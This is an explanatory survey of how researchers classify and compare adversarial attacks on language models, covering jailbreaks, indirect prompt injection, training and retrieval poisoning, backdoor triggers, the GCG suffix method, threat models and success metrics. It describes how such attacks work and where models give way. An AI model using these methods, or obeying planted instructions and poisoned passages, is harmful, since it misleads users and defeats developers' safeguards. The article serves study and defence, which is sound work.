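# Taxonomies of adversarial attacks on language models and how the attacks are compared

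## What are these attacks, and what does it mean to compare them?

An adversarial attack on a language model is a deliberate attempt to make the model behave in a way that its developer or users would not accept. Some attackers type their text straight into a chat window. Others plant it on a web page, in a company's document store, or in the data that a developer will use to train the next model. More than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine-learning systems of all kinds appeared between 2021 and July 2024, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Researchers cope with this volume by sorting attacks into classes and comparing their properties in tables. Understanding these classes and tables requires a rough idea of how a language model works, because attacks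 enter at different points.

### How a language model produces text

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, such as a chatbot's answer, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the text is complete. In the example, if the first token drawn is "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02.

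Developers train the model further so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests. This training makes the model likely to refuse those requests, but nothing in the way it generates text guarantees a refusal.

The same probabilities yield perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. One takes the logarithm of each token's probability given everything before it, averages the logarithms, flips the sign and exponentiates:

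perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier text) )

In the textbook example, the continuation "all the" (token probabilities 0.44, then 0.77) has a perplexity of about 1.7, while "all of" (0.44, then 0.02) has a perplexity of about 10.7. Some attackers use a program to build their text token by token, which often produces gibberish with a far higher perplexity. Defenders can therefore flag high-perplexity text as a possible attack.

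The model usually receives more text than the user typed. Jurafsky and Martin describe the system prompt, instructions that the software silently places before the user's words. Web pages, retrieved documents and tool outputs go into the same input. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these systems' security weaknesses to the mixing of data and instructions in one channel, which lets an attacker slip in an instruction as data.

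### Four kinds of attack

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to produce output that its developer trained it to refuse. The attack happens after training, while the model is in use. For example, a company might train a homework helper to refuse to write whole essays, and a pupil might word a request so that the model writes one anyway. This does slight harm to the school, but developers worry about output that could help someone hurt other people, so Vassilev and colleagues call the attacker's aim "misuse enablement".

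Prompt injection also happens while the model is in use, but the user is usually the victim. For example, a user asks an assistant to compare frying pans, and one manufacturer's web page contains an instruction to recommend that manufacturer's pan. The model complies, and the user buys an inferior pan. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection because its glossary also applies "prompt injection" to instructions that users themselves type to override the developer's. Limiting the term to instructions that a third party places in content the model reads distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaks.

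In training poisoning, the attacker alters a model's training data or training procedure, and the harm reaches whoever uses the finished model, perhaps months later. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch on ordinary text plus a few documents in which random tokens followed a trigger phrase. The finished models wrote normally unless a prompt contained the phrase, in which case they produced gibberish. Researchers call such a hidden, conditional behaviour a backdoor. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, cautions that the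 pattern may not hold for more harmful behaviours or for larger models. The caveat about size matters because, by Jurafsky and Martin's account, today's model families run to many trillions of parameters.

Retrieval poisoning requires a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which lets a model answer from documents it never saw in training, such as a firm's internal files or last week's news. Jurafsky and Martin describe the usual procedure. Before any question arrives, the software cuts the documents into passages of, say, 100 tokens and runs each through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. When a question comes in, the software embeds it too and scores each passage by how similar its embedding is to the question's. The score may be their dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, or their cosine,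 which is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The software then adds the few passages with the highest scores, the "top k", to the prompt beside the question, and the model generates its answer from the combined text. If asked what year *The Magic Flute* premiered, such a system fetches passages about the opera and answers 1791.

The textbook also works out a ranking by hand, using weighted word counts instead of embeddings. For the query "sweet love", the document "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?" scores a cosine of 0.747 and "Sweet sorrow" scores 0.0779, so the first ranks higher. The score measures how closely a passage resembles the query, not whether the passage is true.

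An attacker who can add documents to the collection can exploit that. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks who runs OpenAI and is told "Tim Cook" because someone has planted passages that say so. Each passage must resemble the question closely enough to land in the top k, and must then lead the model to the wrong answer. As with prompt injection, the attack harms the person asking the question, but the passage need not contain an instruction and can simply state a falsehood. The attack takes place while the system is in use and leaves the model unchanged, so an operator can undo it by finding and deleting the passages, which is easier than repairing a poisoned model.

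The 2024 experiments tested models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Planting five passages per question in a collection of about 2.7 million texts produced the attacker's answer for 97% of the questions from one dataset. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that the attack works only when the system retrieves more planted passages than passages with the correct answer.

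### The terms of an experiment

A figure like 97% means little without knowing what the attacker could do. Researchers describe this in a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. In Zou and colleagues' threat model, the attacker picks questions and wants the language model to give a specific wrong answer to each. The attacker can add a handful of passages per question to the collection, but can't read the rest of it or query the language model.

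A single assumption in the threat model can decide the conclusion. Earlier work on poisoning the first stage of training assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' study was trained on 260 billion tokens, so 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used. Under that assumption, large models look well protected by their size. Souly and colleagues instead gave the attacker a fixed number of documents and found that size no longer protected the models, at least against their simple backdoor.

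The access level is the part of the threat model that covers what the attacker can see of the target. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's text output. Some services fall in between because they also return token probabilities or logits (the raw scores used to compute those probabilities). In a system with several parts, the attacker can have a different level of access to each. The white-box attacker in *PoisonedRAG* knows the parameters of the retriever, which finds passages for the language model, but has no access to the language model itself. The paper's black-box attacker cannot even query the retriever, which is a stricter limit than most authors mean by "black-box".

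Many attackers use a computer to search for a text that works. The objective is the quantity that the search tries to maximise or minimise, and the optimiser is the search procedure. For example, the objective for retrieval poisoning in *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) is a candidate document's average cosine similarity to a set of queries plus a readability score. The optimiser is beam search, which extends several candidate texts token by token and keeps the best ones at every step. In principle, the same objective could be used with a different optimiser. Published attacks with names, such as the jailbreak methods GCG and PAIR, combine an objective and an optimiser with a rule about where in the input the text goes.

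A judge then decides whether each attempt worked. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model; Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o in one experiment to sort answers into compliance and refusal. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. What counts as an attempt differs from paper to paper. In *PoisonedRAG* it is a target question, and the attempt succeeds if the system gives the attacker's answer. Souly and colleagues also built a backdoor that switches a model from English to German, and measured how often the language changed after the trigger phrase. They also reported how often the model kept to its language without the trigger. This second rate is needed because a model that always switched to German would score perfectly on the first. For the gibberish backdoor, they compared the perplexity of outputs with and without the trigger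 instead of reporting a success rate. They treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack and found rises above 200 by the end of training.

Two more terms describe how widely one attack text works. Universality is how well it works across many requests or queries. A *PoisonedRAG* passage has little universality because the attacker writes it for one question. Transfer is how well a text built on one model works on another, which matters when the attacker lacks access to the target model's weights. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, an attacker can develop a text on a model whose weights are public and then try it on a closed commercial one.

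### Taxonomy, feature table and benchmark

People compare attacks using three tools that are easy to confuse, partly because all three can be tables with names down the side. *PoisonedRAG* has appeared in each of them, or in something close to it.

A taxonomy assigns attacks to classes. The NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts them by criteria such as the stage at which they occur and what the attacker controls, and it pairs the classes with known defences. A team whose product reads web pages can use it in planning to look up what the owner of a hostile page might achieve, which defences exist and which tests would be relevant. However, an attack's class depends partly on who sorts it. The NIST taxonomy lists *PoisonedRAG* under indirect prompt injection, while *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) places it among attacks on the training phase, although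 it leaves the training data unchanged. *PoisonedRAG* itself distinguishes its attack from both classes.

A feature table records which properties each method has. The one in *Adversarial Decoding* covers ten methods and eight properties. According to the table, *PoisonedRAG* can poison retrieval for only a single query, cannot jailbreak, needs black-box access, and produces low-perplexity text, but not quickly. Only *Adversarial Decoding*'s own method has a "yes" in every yes-or-no column. Such a table is a legitimate way to show that a method is new, but the people who propose the method also choose the columns.

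A benchmark is a shared test, with a set of tasks and a way of scoring the results. HarmBench and JailbreakBench test how easily jailbreaks work on models. AgentDojo does the same for prompt injection against agents, which are models that act through software tools. A developer can use the scores to choose between two models or two defences, provided that the test conditions match. Vassilev and colleagues complain that conditions in this field routinely don't match. The 97% for *PoisonedRAG* is a similar score, but it comes from the paper's own experiments rather than a shared test.

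Mixing up the tools leads to mistakes. A feature table would have the same "yes" in its jailbreak column for a method that works nine times in ten and one that works once in ten. The 97% figure doesn't show that the attacker has to write new passages for every question, which would matter a lot to someone who wanted to corrupt ten thousand answers.

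## How do researchers sort attacks into families?

Anyone who sorts attacks has to pick a question to sort by. One can ask when the attack takes place, what the attacker wants, what the attacker can see of the model, how the attacker found the text, or why the model gave way. Each of these questions, or axes, yields different families. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, read 44 published schemes for attacks on language models, copied out their 1,488 categories and found no agreed axis. Many schemes mix several in one list. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey that security researchers write, and several surveys share the title.)

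### Stage, goal, capability and knowledge

The NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks on generative models separately by the stage of the model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The four goals are to stop other people from getting timely use of the system (availability breakdown), make the system serve the attacker's ends (integrity violation), expose restricted information (privacy compromise), and get around the owner's restrictions (misuse enablement). The capabilities are control of training data, control of the model itself (through its weights or a fine-tuning service), control of resources the model will read, such as web pages, and query access.

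One class of attack can serve several goals, so it can be listed more than once. Indirect prompt injection has one identifying number in the NIST index but is listed under availability, integrity and privacy, because a planted instruction could make an assistant fail, mislead its user or send the user's data elsewhere. A company can use the scheme to rule out attacks. If its product reads no outside documents, outsiders have no resource control, so attacks that require it don't apply.

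The NIST axes are less useful for classifying the attack text itself. For jailbreak techniques, Vassilev and colleagues instead group attacks by whether the attacker found the text by optimisation, by hand, or with another language model that writes and refines attempts.

A taxonomy can also use goals as its only top-level axis. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) covers 88 works on models that handle images, audio or video as well as text, and sorts each attack by its main goal. The survey doesn't divide attacks by medium because the same attack can work across several media, so related attacks would end up far apart. It acknowledges that real attacks often have more than one goal, but still puts each attack in one category.

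### Access and search method

Some researchers sort attacks first by the attacker's access to the model. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 studies of prompt security, divides jailbreak techniques into black-box and white-box. The black-box techniques are rewording and disguising a request, searching with feedback from the target, using another language model as a helper, and spreading a request over several turns. The white-box techniques either alter the model or use its internal signals to search for an attack text. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot can't compute gradients or edit weights, so Hong and colleagues treat white-box attacks as a different threat rather than a stronger version of the same one.

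Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, add the search method as a criterion. They tabulate 18 automated jailbreak methods by access, by whether the method rewrites the request or appends new tokens to it, by whether the result is readable, and by whether the search uses gradients or another algorithm. They form groups using only the first three properties because, they argue, it is hard to build a defence against one particular search algorithm. A defender can act on the other three properties. For instance, a perplexity filter catches unreadable text however the attacker produced it.

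Attacks don't always sort neatly by the access they require, because an attacker may need white-box access only while building the text, which can then transfer to a closed model. Hong and colleagues label the jailbreak method GCG as white-box in their experiments, but also cite the paper that introduced it as an example of black-box optimisation.

### Why safety training fails

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) grouped attacks by the weakness in the model that each attack exploits, rather than by what the attacker does. They proposed two such weaknesses, and researchers still use both.

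Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. An attacker can make these objectives conflict by adding a harmless-looking instruction that is hard to follow while refusing the request.

Mismatched generalisation arises because general training uses far more varied text than safety training. The model can therefore process forms of language, such as encodings or rare languages, in which it was never trained to refuse. It may answer a request written in one of these forms that it would otherwise refuse.

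These are claims about causes, so Wei and colleagues could test them by changing one thing at a time. In one experiment on GPT-4, they reversed the instructions that discouraged refusal and left the rest of the attack as it was. The reversed version obtained no forbidden answers. This supports the view that the conflict between instructions made the original attack succeed, at least for that attack and that 2023 model. They also predicted that making models larger would not remove competing objectives, since the conflict lies in what developers train for, and could worsen mismatched generalisation if abilities grew faster than safety training.

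Peláez-González and colleagues represent these ideas as regions of text. The largest region holds everything the model saw in general training. Inside it are a region of helpful responses and a region of harmful ones, both taken from the safety training data. Competing objectives occur where the helpful and harmful regions overlap, and mismatched generalisation occurs in text that safety training did not cover. The researchers add a third weakness, lack of robustness, which occurs where the harmful region has too few training examples. There the model usually refuses, but a small change to the input can make it answer. A fourth class contains attacks that combine at least two of these weaknesses.

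The distinction between areas that safety training did not reach and areas it covered thinly is clear on the diagram but hard to apply, because classifying an attack requires inspecting the safety-training data, which developers of commercial models seldom publish. The two papers also classify a well-known weakness differently. Once a model has begun a compliant answer, it tends to continue. Wei and colleagues attribute this to competing objectives, because a sudden refusal would be an implausible continuation. Peláez-González and colleagues discuss the case in which the attacker writes the opening directly into the model's output, and they classify it as mismatched generalisation.

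### Dominant mechanism

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how well models resist jailbreaks, sort attacks by what they call the dominant mechanism. There are seven types:

- Logprob-based attacks use token probabilities, gradients or similar signals to choose the next attempt.
- Shuffle-based attacks make small surface edits, such as reordering or respacing the text.
- LLM-based attacks have another language model write and refine the prompt.
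- Multi-round attacks build up to the request over a conversation.
- Flaw-based attacks exploit a weakness of particular models, such as poor handling of some languages.
- Strategy-based attacks rely on a manipulative framing that a person designed.
- Template-based attacks start from complete prompts and mutate them.

The survey's comparison table sorts 34 published methods into these types. For each method, it lists the access level, whether the method needs feedback from the target, which helpers it requires and how varied its prompts are. By a count of the table's rows, 23 of the 34 methods are logprob-based, strategy-based or LLM-based, and only one, GPTFuzzer, is template-based.

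The word "mechanism" covers several different things here. "Logprob-based" refers to the information that guides the search, "LLM-based" to the tool that writes the text, "multi-round" to the way the text is delivered, and "flaw-based" to the weakness in the target. One attack could use a language model to write a multi-round conversation that exploits the target's weakness in some language. Xu and colleagues classify such attacks by their dominant mechanism, which gives every method one place in the table, but the person filling in the table must judge which mechanism dominates.

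### Target and defence layer

The most ambitious attempt to sort attacks is *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks. The researchers started with 932 papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026. They had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, list every specific attack in each paper, leaving out defences, umbrella terms and attacks on training. It found 6,366 mentions of attacks in 863 of the papers.

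Many of these mentions were different names for the same attack. The researchers merged them using more than 50 hand-made clusters of variants, along with rules that kept specific methods such as GCG separate from broad labels such as "gradient-based". This left 2,521 attack groups.

They also built a tree with 507 end points, or leaves, for sorting the groups. Jailbreaking has 316 leaves, prompt injection 47, information disclosure 35, service disruption 26 and manipulation of the decoding process 6. The remaining 77 cover methods of generating attacks rather than attacks themselves. Fewer than 5% of the groups matched a leaf by name, so Gemini sorted the rest by meaning. This left 401 leaves with at least one group. The other 106 are empty placeholders for attacks that the researchers knew from elsewhere or thought possible.

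The tree shows how researchers write about attacks. To show what attacks do, Iyer and colleagues placed the same leaves in a matrix of four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's targets, adapted from STRIDE, a long-established checklist of threats to software: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The columns are the layers of defence that an attack gets past. Each column has a definition in terms of an ideal defence that would stop everything in it:

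- Instructional: the model always ranks instructions by their proper authority.
- Persuasion: safety training withstands manipulation.
- Obfuscation: the model sees through every disguise of a text.
- Cross-modal: safety measures work equally well for text, images and sound.
- Indirect injection: the model always tells the system's and the user's instructions from outside data.
- Model internals: the architecture itself resists interference.

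The numbers of leaves in the 24 cells are as follows.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | 0 | 68 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 35 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |

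A tie-breaking rule separates the top two rows. An attack is a safety bypass if it succeeds when the model writes something harmful, and hijacking if it succeeds when the model does something, such as calling a tool. The rule is based on the remedies, since filtering text helps against safety bypasses and restricting the software's permissions helps against hijacking.

Safety bypass has 74% of the leaves. That share reflects what researchers chose to publish on and how finely Iyer and colleagues divided it, so it doesn't measure how much of the danger comes from safety bypass. They built the matrix mainly to find out which cells public benchmarks test.

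How far can one trust the filing? Experts checked 200 of Gemini's decisions and accepted 184, or 92.0%. On 115 attacks, two experts also worked independently. They chose the same cell of the matrix 86.1% of the time and the same leaf 70.4% of the time. Raw agreement can flatter a scheme with few classes, since two people will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

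A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the 507 leaves, kappa was 0.70, almost the same as the raw figure, because two people would rarely choose the same leaf by chance. For the 24 cells, it was 0.84. This kappa and the raw agreement imply a chance agreement of about 13%, which makes sense when a few cells hold most of the attacks.

The 92.0% is less certain than it sounds because, in the sample that two experts checked, one accepted 92% of Gemini's choices and the other only 72%. In most of their disagreements over leaves, the lenient expert accepted Gemini's leaf and the strict one wanted a more specific leaf on the same branch. Iyer and colleagues also had a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, classify the 200 attacks again. It chose the same row as Gemini for 94.5%, the same cell for 80.5% and the same leaf for 63.0%. Statements about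 rows are therefore reliable, but the number of attacks assigned to a single leaf could change a good deal with a different reader.

### Where does GCG belong?

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023, is probably the best-known automated jailbreak method. It uses gradients to adjust a string of tokens at the end of a request until the model is likely to start its answer compliantly. The string usually looks like gibberish. Nearly every classification scheme has a place for GCG, so comparing those places shows how much an attack's family depends on the axis used for sorting.

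| Scheme | Sorts by | Where GCG goes |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Stage, goal, capability and knowledge, then technique | Optimisation-based jailbreak of a deployed model |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Weakness in safety training | Lack of robustness |
| Xu and colleagues | Dominant mechanism | Logprob-based |
| Hong and colleagues | Access, then technique | White-box; both suffix manipulation and gradient-based optimisation |
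| Iyer and colleagues, tree | Role in the literature | Method of generating attacks |
| Iyer and colleagues, matrix | Target and defence layer | Safety bypass by obfuscation |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Construction of the text | Outside the scheme; its output is usually obfuscation |

GCG is a search method in Iyer and colleagues' tree, a jailbreak in the NIST taxonomy and an obfuscation attack in the matrix. These placements are compatible because "GCG" can mean the program that searches, the use researchers usually make of it, or the text it produces. For this reason, Iyer and colleagues keep "GCG" and its product, "adversarial suffix", as separate groups. They point out that the same program could produce a prompt injection. Calling GCG a jailbreak therefore describes its most common use so far rather than a property of the search.

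The obfuscation label is the most doubtful of these. Iyer and colleagues define that column in terms of a model that could decode every disguise, but a GCG string has no hidden message to decode. They also say the string gets past input filters, although its high perplexity makes it one of the easier attacks for a filter to spot. Damianakis and Psounis use the same label, but their broader definition expressly includes text paired with a meaningless string. They add that the string works by forcing the model to begin its response compliantly, which they count as a different class.

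This method is also hard to place in Wei and colleagues' two classes. Its search for a compliant opening suggests competing objectives, but the odd string is unlike anything in ordinary safety training, which suggests mismatched generalisation. Vassilev and colleagues avoid the choice by using the two classes only for attacks that people write by hand. Peláez-González and colleagues needed their third weakness largely to cover methods like this one.

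The names of attacks cause as much trouble as their classes. Iyer and colleagues found GCG under 29 names in 376 papers, and another method, AutoDAN, under 11 names in 259. Counting attacks by name would therefore count GCG many times, and searching for a single name would miss part of the evidence about it. Different methods can also share a name. Peláez-González and colleagues list two methods called AutoDAN, one guided by gradients and the other by a genetic algorithm, which creates new prompts from the best earlier ones. A success rate for "AutoDAN" is of little use unless the reader knows which method was tested.

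### Why families overlap

The common names for attacks describe different properties, so one attack can fit several names. "Jailbreak" refers to the user's goal, "training poisoning" to the stage at which the attacker intervenes, and "prompt injection" to the place where the instruction enters.

A backdoor can be a jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who poison the data used in safety training so that a certain word makes the model, once in use, answer all kinds of forbidden requests. Hong and colleagues list planting a backdoor as a white-box jailbreak technique. Iyer and colleagues leave it out of their tree, along with the other 413 training-time attack types that Gemini found, and Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the training data. The surveys treat backdoors differently because they have different scopes, not because they disagree about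 what backdoors are.

One solution is to give each attack every label that applies. Hong and colleagues do this because, they argue, a single dominant label would hide combinations of techniques. PAIR, for example, gets one label for having a language model write the prompts and another for dividing the work among several models. They also keep three linked taxonomies, for attacks, defences and model weaknesses, which separate what the attacker does from why it works. GCG is listed under the weakness "conditional compliance", meaning that the model behaves safely except under particular conditions. Hong and colleagues warn that such a label is only a plausible link and doesn't prove that the weakness caused the attack to succeed.

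Damianakis and Psounis label pieces of text rather than whole attacks. Their scheme covers prompt injection, which they define to include instructions that users type to override the developer's. Its six classes depend on what the attacker changed: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason given for complying, the imagined situation, or the required form of the answer. Each piece of text gets one class, though a disguised piece can have a second, and the whole attack gets all the classes of its pieces. Among 4,663 templates from public benchmarks, the median attack had two classes and 38% had only one. If that is typical, a scheme that allows one label per attack loses information about most attacks.

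When attacks can have more than one label, the labels' shares no longer add up to 100%, and a label may apply to so many attacks that it does little to tell them apart. Damianakis and Psounis found their first class, manipulation of the instruction itself, in 99% of the benchmark templates.

### How good are the schemes?

Computer-security researchers drew up criteria for a good taxonomy long before language models became a target, and four are especially relevant here. The classes should be exclusive, so that no item belongs to more than one, and exhaustive, so that every item belongs somewhere. The scheme should also be repeatable, meaning that different people classify the same item in the same way, and useful for some purpose.

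Every scheme has to compromise to place each attack in only one family. Xu and colleagues judge which mechanism dominates, while Iyer and colleagues use fixed rules. A drawback of the rules is that they leave an empty cell in the matrix, where an instruction planted in outside data would cause a safety bypass. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but these usually have to defeat both the separation of data from instructions and the safety training. They don't fit naturally in the matrix because it records only one layer of defence per attack.

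A taxonomy can cover every attack if one of its classes is broad enough to hold anything. Damianakis and Psounis report that none of the 1,488 older categories required a seventh class. However, 709 of those categories concerned matters the taxonomy excludes, such as goals and search methods, and any instruction that fits no other class goes into the first class by rule. They call six a working approximation and require any new class to have a mechanism that the existing ones can't express, at least three independent sources or incidents, and a defence of its own. Of Iyer and colleagues' 507 leaves, 60 are catch-alls that each hold ten or more distinct techniques, so their taxonomy is less complete than the number of leaves suggests. One leaf, for altered images, holds 126 attacks. Their automated reading also found only 76 of the 85 attacks that an expert identified in a sample of papers.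 The nine it missed, including *PoisonedRAG*, were all lesser-known.

The highest kappa for repeatability comes from one of the simplest schemes. *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) reports 0.89 for six categories of attack prompt. Iyer and colleagues' tree has a kappa of 0.70, but choosing among its 507 options is much harder than choosing among six, so the higher score doesn't make the simpler scheme better. High agreement also doesn't show that the categories make sense together. The six include obfuscation, which is a way of writing, and privilege escalation, which is an aim, so a disguised attempt to gain privileges fits both. People can still agree on where to put such a prompt if they share a habit or a rule for it.

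Damianakis and Psounis checked their automated labels against labels that Damianakis gave 300 attacks without seeing the automated ones. The F1 score, which is 1 when two sets of labels are identical, was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for the finer techniques. Some of the agreement on classes must have been easy to reach because the first class applies so widely. A stricter test would use people who did not help design the scheme.

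The most useful classification depends on the reader's purpose. Someone deciding whether an online service should return token probabilities can look at Xu and colleagues' logprob-based type to see which attacks might benefit from them. Wei and colleagues' classification by cause is more useful for designing safety training, while someone assembling test cases needs to know how attack texts differ. For this last purpose, Damianakis and Psounis compared the benchmark templates with 4,000 templates from a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. Obfuscation appeared in 5% of the benchmark templates and 69% of the competition templates. A classification by goal would not have shown this difference, because an attacker can disguise a request for any goal.

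The choice of scheme can change the result of an experiment. When Hong and colleagues compared families of attacks on open-weight models, attacks that used a language model to help with the search seemed to have an advantage. The advantage reversed when they left out one method, GPTFuzzer, which Xu and colleagues don't count as LLM-based.

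## What properties describe a poisoning attack?

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, cover only attacks on training, which several of the surveys above leave out. They searched for papers published since 2018, kept 65 and recorded 34 traits of each. They used these traits to build a "threat model" for poisoning, with four specifications that describe the attacker's choices and six metrics that measure how well the attack works. Their use of the term is broader than usual because it includes results as well as assumptions.

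### The attacker's four choices

Suppose a company trains a model to sort email into spam and legitimate mail. A spammer manages to slip some spam into the training data. Each of these emails contains an odd phrase and carries the label "legitimate". The model learns to associate the phrase with legitimate mail, and from then on the spammer's emails get through if they contain it. In the review's terms, the spammer has made four choices:

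- The poison set is the data that the attacker picks to tamper with, in this case some of the spam.
- The trigger function is the change made to each item, in this case adding the phrase. A separate function changes the label.
- The poison behaviour is the output that the attacker wants, in this case "legitimate".
- The deployment is how the poison reaches the victim, and whether the attacker uses a trigger at all.

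An attacker can avoid the need for a trigger by changing only the labels in the training data. If the spammer relabels every training email about a certain brand of watch as legitimate, later emails about that watch may get through the filter without any changes to their text. Fendley and colleagues call this an identity trigger, after the identity function in mathematics, which returns its input unchanged.

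The poison set, trigger and behaviour can each be concrete or "meta". A concrete trigger is a fixed operation on the text, such as inserting a particular string. A meta-trigger changes the text so that it expresses a concept or has a general feature, such as an unusual sentence structure. For the poison set, an attacker can select every text that contains a certain name (concrete) or every text that discusses politics (meta). The behaviour can be a particular label (concrete) or any output that contains an insult (meta). For the insult, a scoring function assigns a score from 0 to 1 for how insulting the output is.

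The distinction matters for defence. A well-known defence called ONION looks for words whose removal makes a text more fluent. This works well for finding a nonsense word inserted into a sentence, but there is no such word to remove when the trigger is the sentence's structure. Concrete triggers can also be hard to spot. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists tokens, whole sentences and writing styles as triggers for text. A whole sentence is a concrete trigger because it is a fixed string, but it can be grammatical, and Fendley and colleagues report that such sentences also defeat ONION.

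### Data poisoning and model poisoning

Some researchers use "poisoning" only for tampering with training data, while others include attacks in which the attacker trains the model and hands it over. Fendley and colleagues call the first kind data poisoning and the second model poisoning. In data poisoning, the victim trains the model on the tampered data using their own procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training procedure and can add a term to the loss that rewards the bad behaviour. The attacker may also tamper with the data.

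The NIST taxonomy makes nearly the same distinction and describes practical ways to carry out both kinds of attack. Some datasets are published as lists of web addresses, so a data poisoner may be able to buy an expired domain on the list and change its content. A model poisoner can offer a pre-trained model for others to build on.

It would be unfair to compare poisoning attacks without stating whether each one poisons the model or the training data. A model poisoner can try different training settings until the backdoor works and then release the result, while a data poisoner cannot be sure that the victim's training will have the intended effect. This difference is smaller in published experiments because, as Fendley and colleagues point out, many papers on data poisoning assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. The victim's options also differ, since someone who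 receives only finished weights has no training data to inspect.

### Measuring a poisoning attack

The attack success rate is an average over test inputs that contain the trigger:

attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ F(correct answer, model's answer to the triggered input)

Here n is the number of triggered inputs, and F is a success function that the attacker defines. In an untargeted attack, F is 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. In a targeted attack, F is 1 if the answer is the one the attacker wanted. For a meta-task such as producing insults, F can take any value from 0 to 1.

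Clean performance is the same kind of average over m inputs without the trigger:

clean performance = (1/m) × Σ score(model's answer, correct answer)

For a classifier, this is accuracy. An attacker wants it to stay close to an unpoisoned model's accuracy, since a drop might prompt someone to investigate.

Efficiency depends on the poison rate:

poison rate = poisoned training examples / all training examples

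Efficiency isn't a single number but the relationship between the poison rate and the other metrics, so researchers usually plot it as a curve. In the spam example, suppose the company has 10,000 training emails and tests each version of the model on 200 spam emails with the phrase and 1,000 ordinary emails. The results (invented for illustration) might look like this:

| Poisoned emails | Poison rate | Triggered spam let through | Attack success rate | Clean performance |
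|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 of 200 | 5% | 96.0% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 120 of 200 | 60% | 95.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 180 of 200 | 90% | 95.2% |
| 200 | 2% | 184 of 200 | 92% | 94.5% |

Doubling the number of poisoned emails from 50 to 100 raises the attack's success rate by 30 percentage points, but doubling it again to 200 adds only 2 more. The papers in the review show the same pattern of diminishing returns, usually with a 1–2% loss in accuracy on clean inputs.

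The row for zero poisoned emails is useful because the formula doesn't subtract ordinary mistakes, and the unpoisoned model already lets 5% of the triggered spam through. The choice of test emails also affects the score because the targeted success function ignores the correct answer. If half of the test emails had been legitimate, classifying them correctly would have counted as success.

Persistence is the attack success rate after someone has changed the poisoned model:

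persistence under a change δ = attack success rate of δ(poisoned model)

The change δ could be further training, a defence or adaptation to a new task. If the company trains the 1% model further on clean email and 60 of the 200 triggered emails still get through, persistence is 30%. Interpreting this score requires the original 90%, because an attack that started at 30% and lost nothing would also score 30%.

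Persistence also has to be stated for a particular change to the model. Fendley and colleagues describe backdoors from 2024 that were triggered by headlines about future events. Training on clean examples removed these completely, but other backdoors survived further training, including some in models that write code. All four papers in the review that tested fine-pruning (further training combined with deleting weights) or fine-mixing (further training combined with blending in clean weights) found them effective. Recording persistence as a plain "yes" would hide these differences. In security, persistence can also mean that an intruder keeps access to a system through restarts and password changes, as in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.

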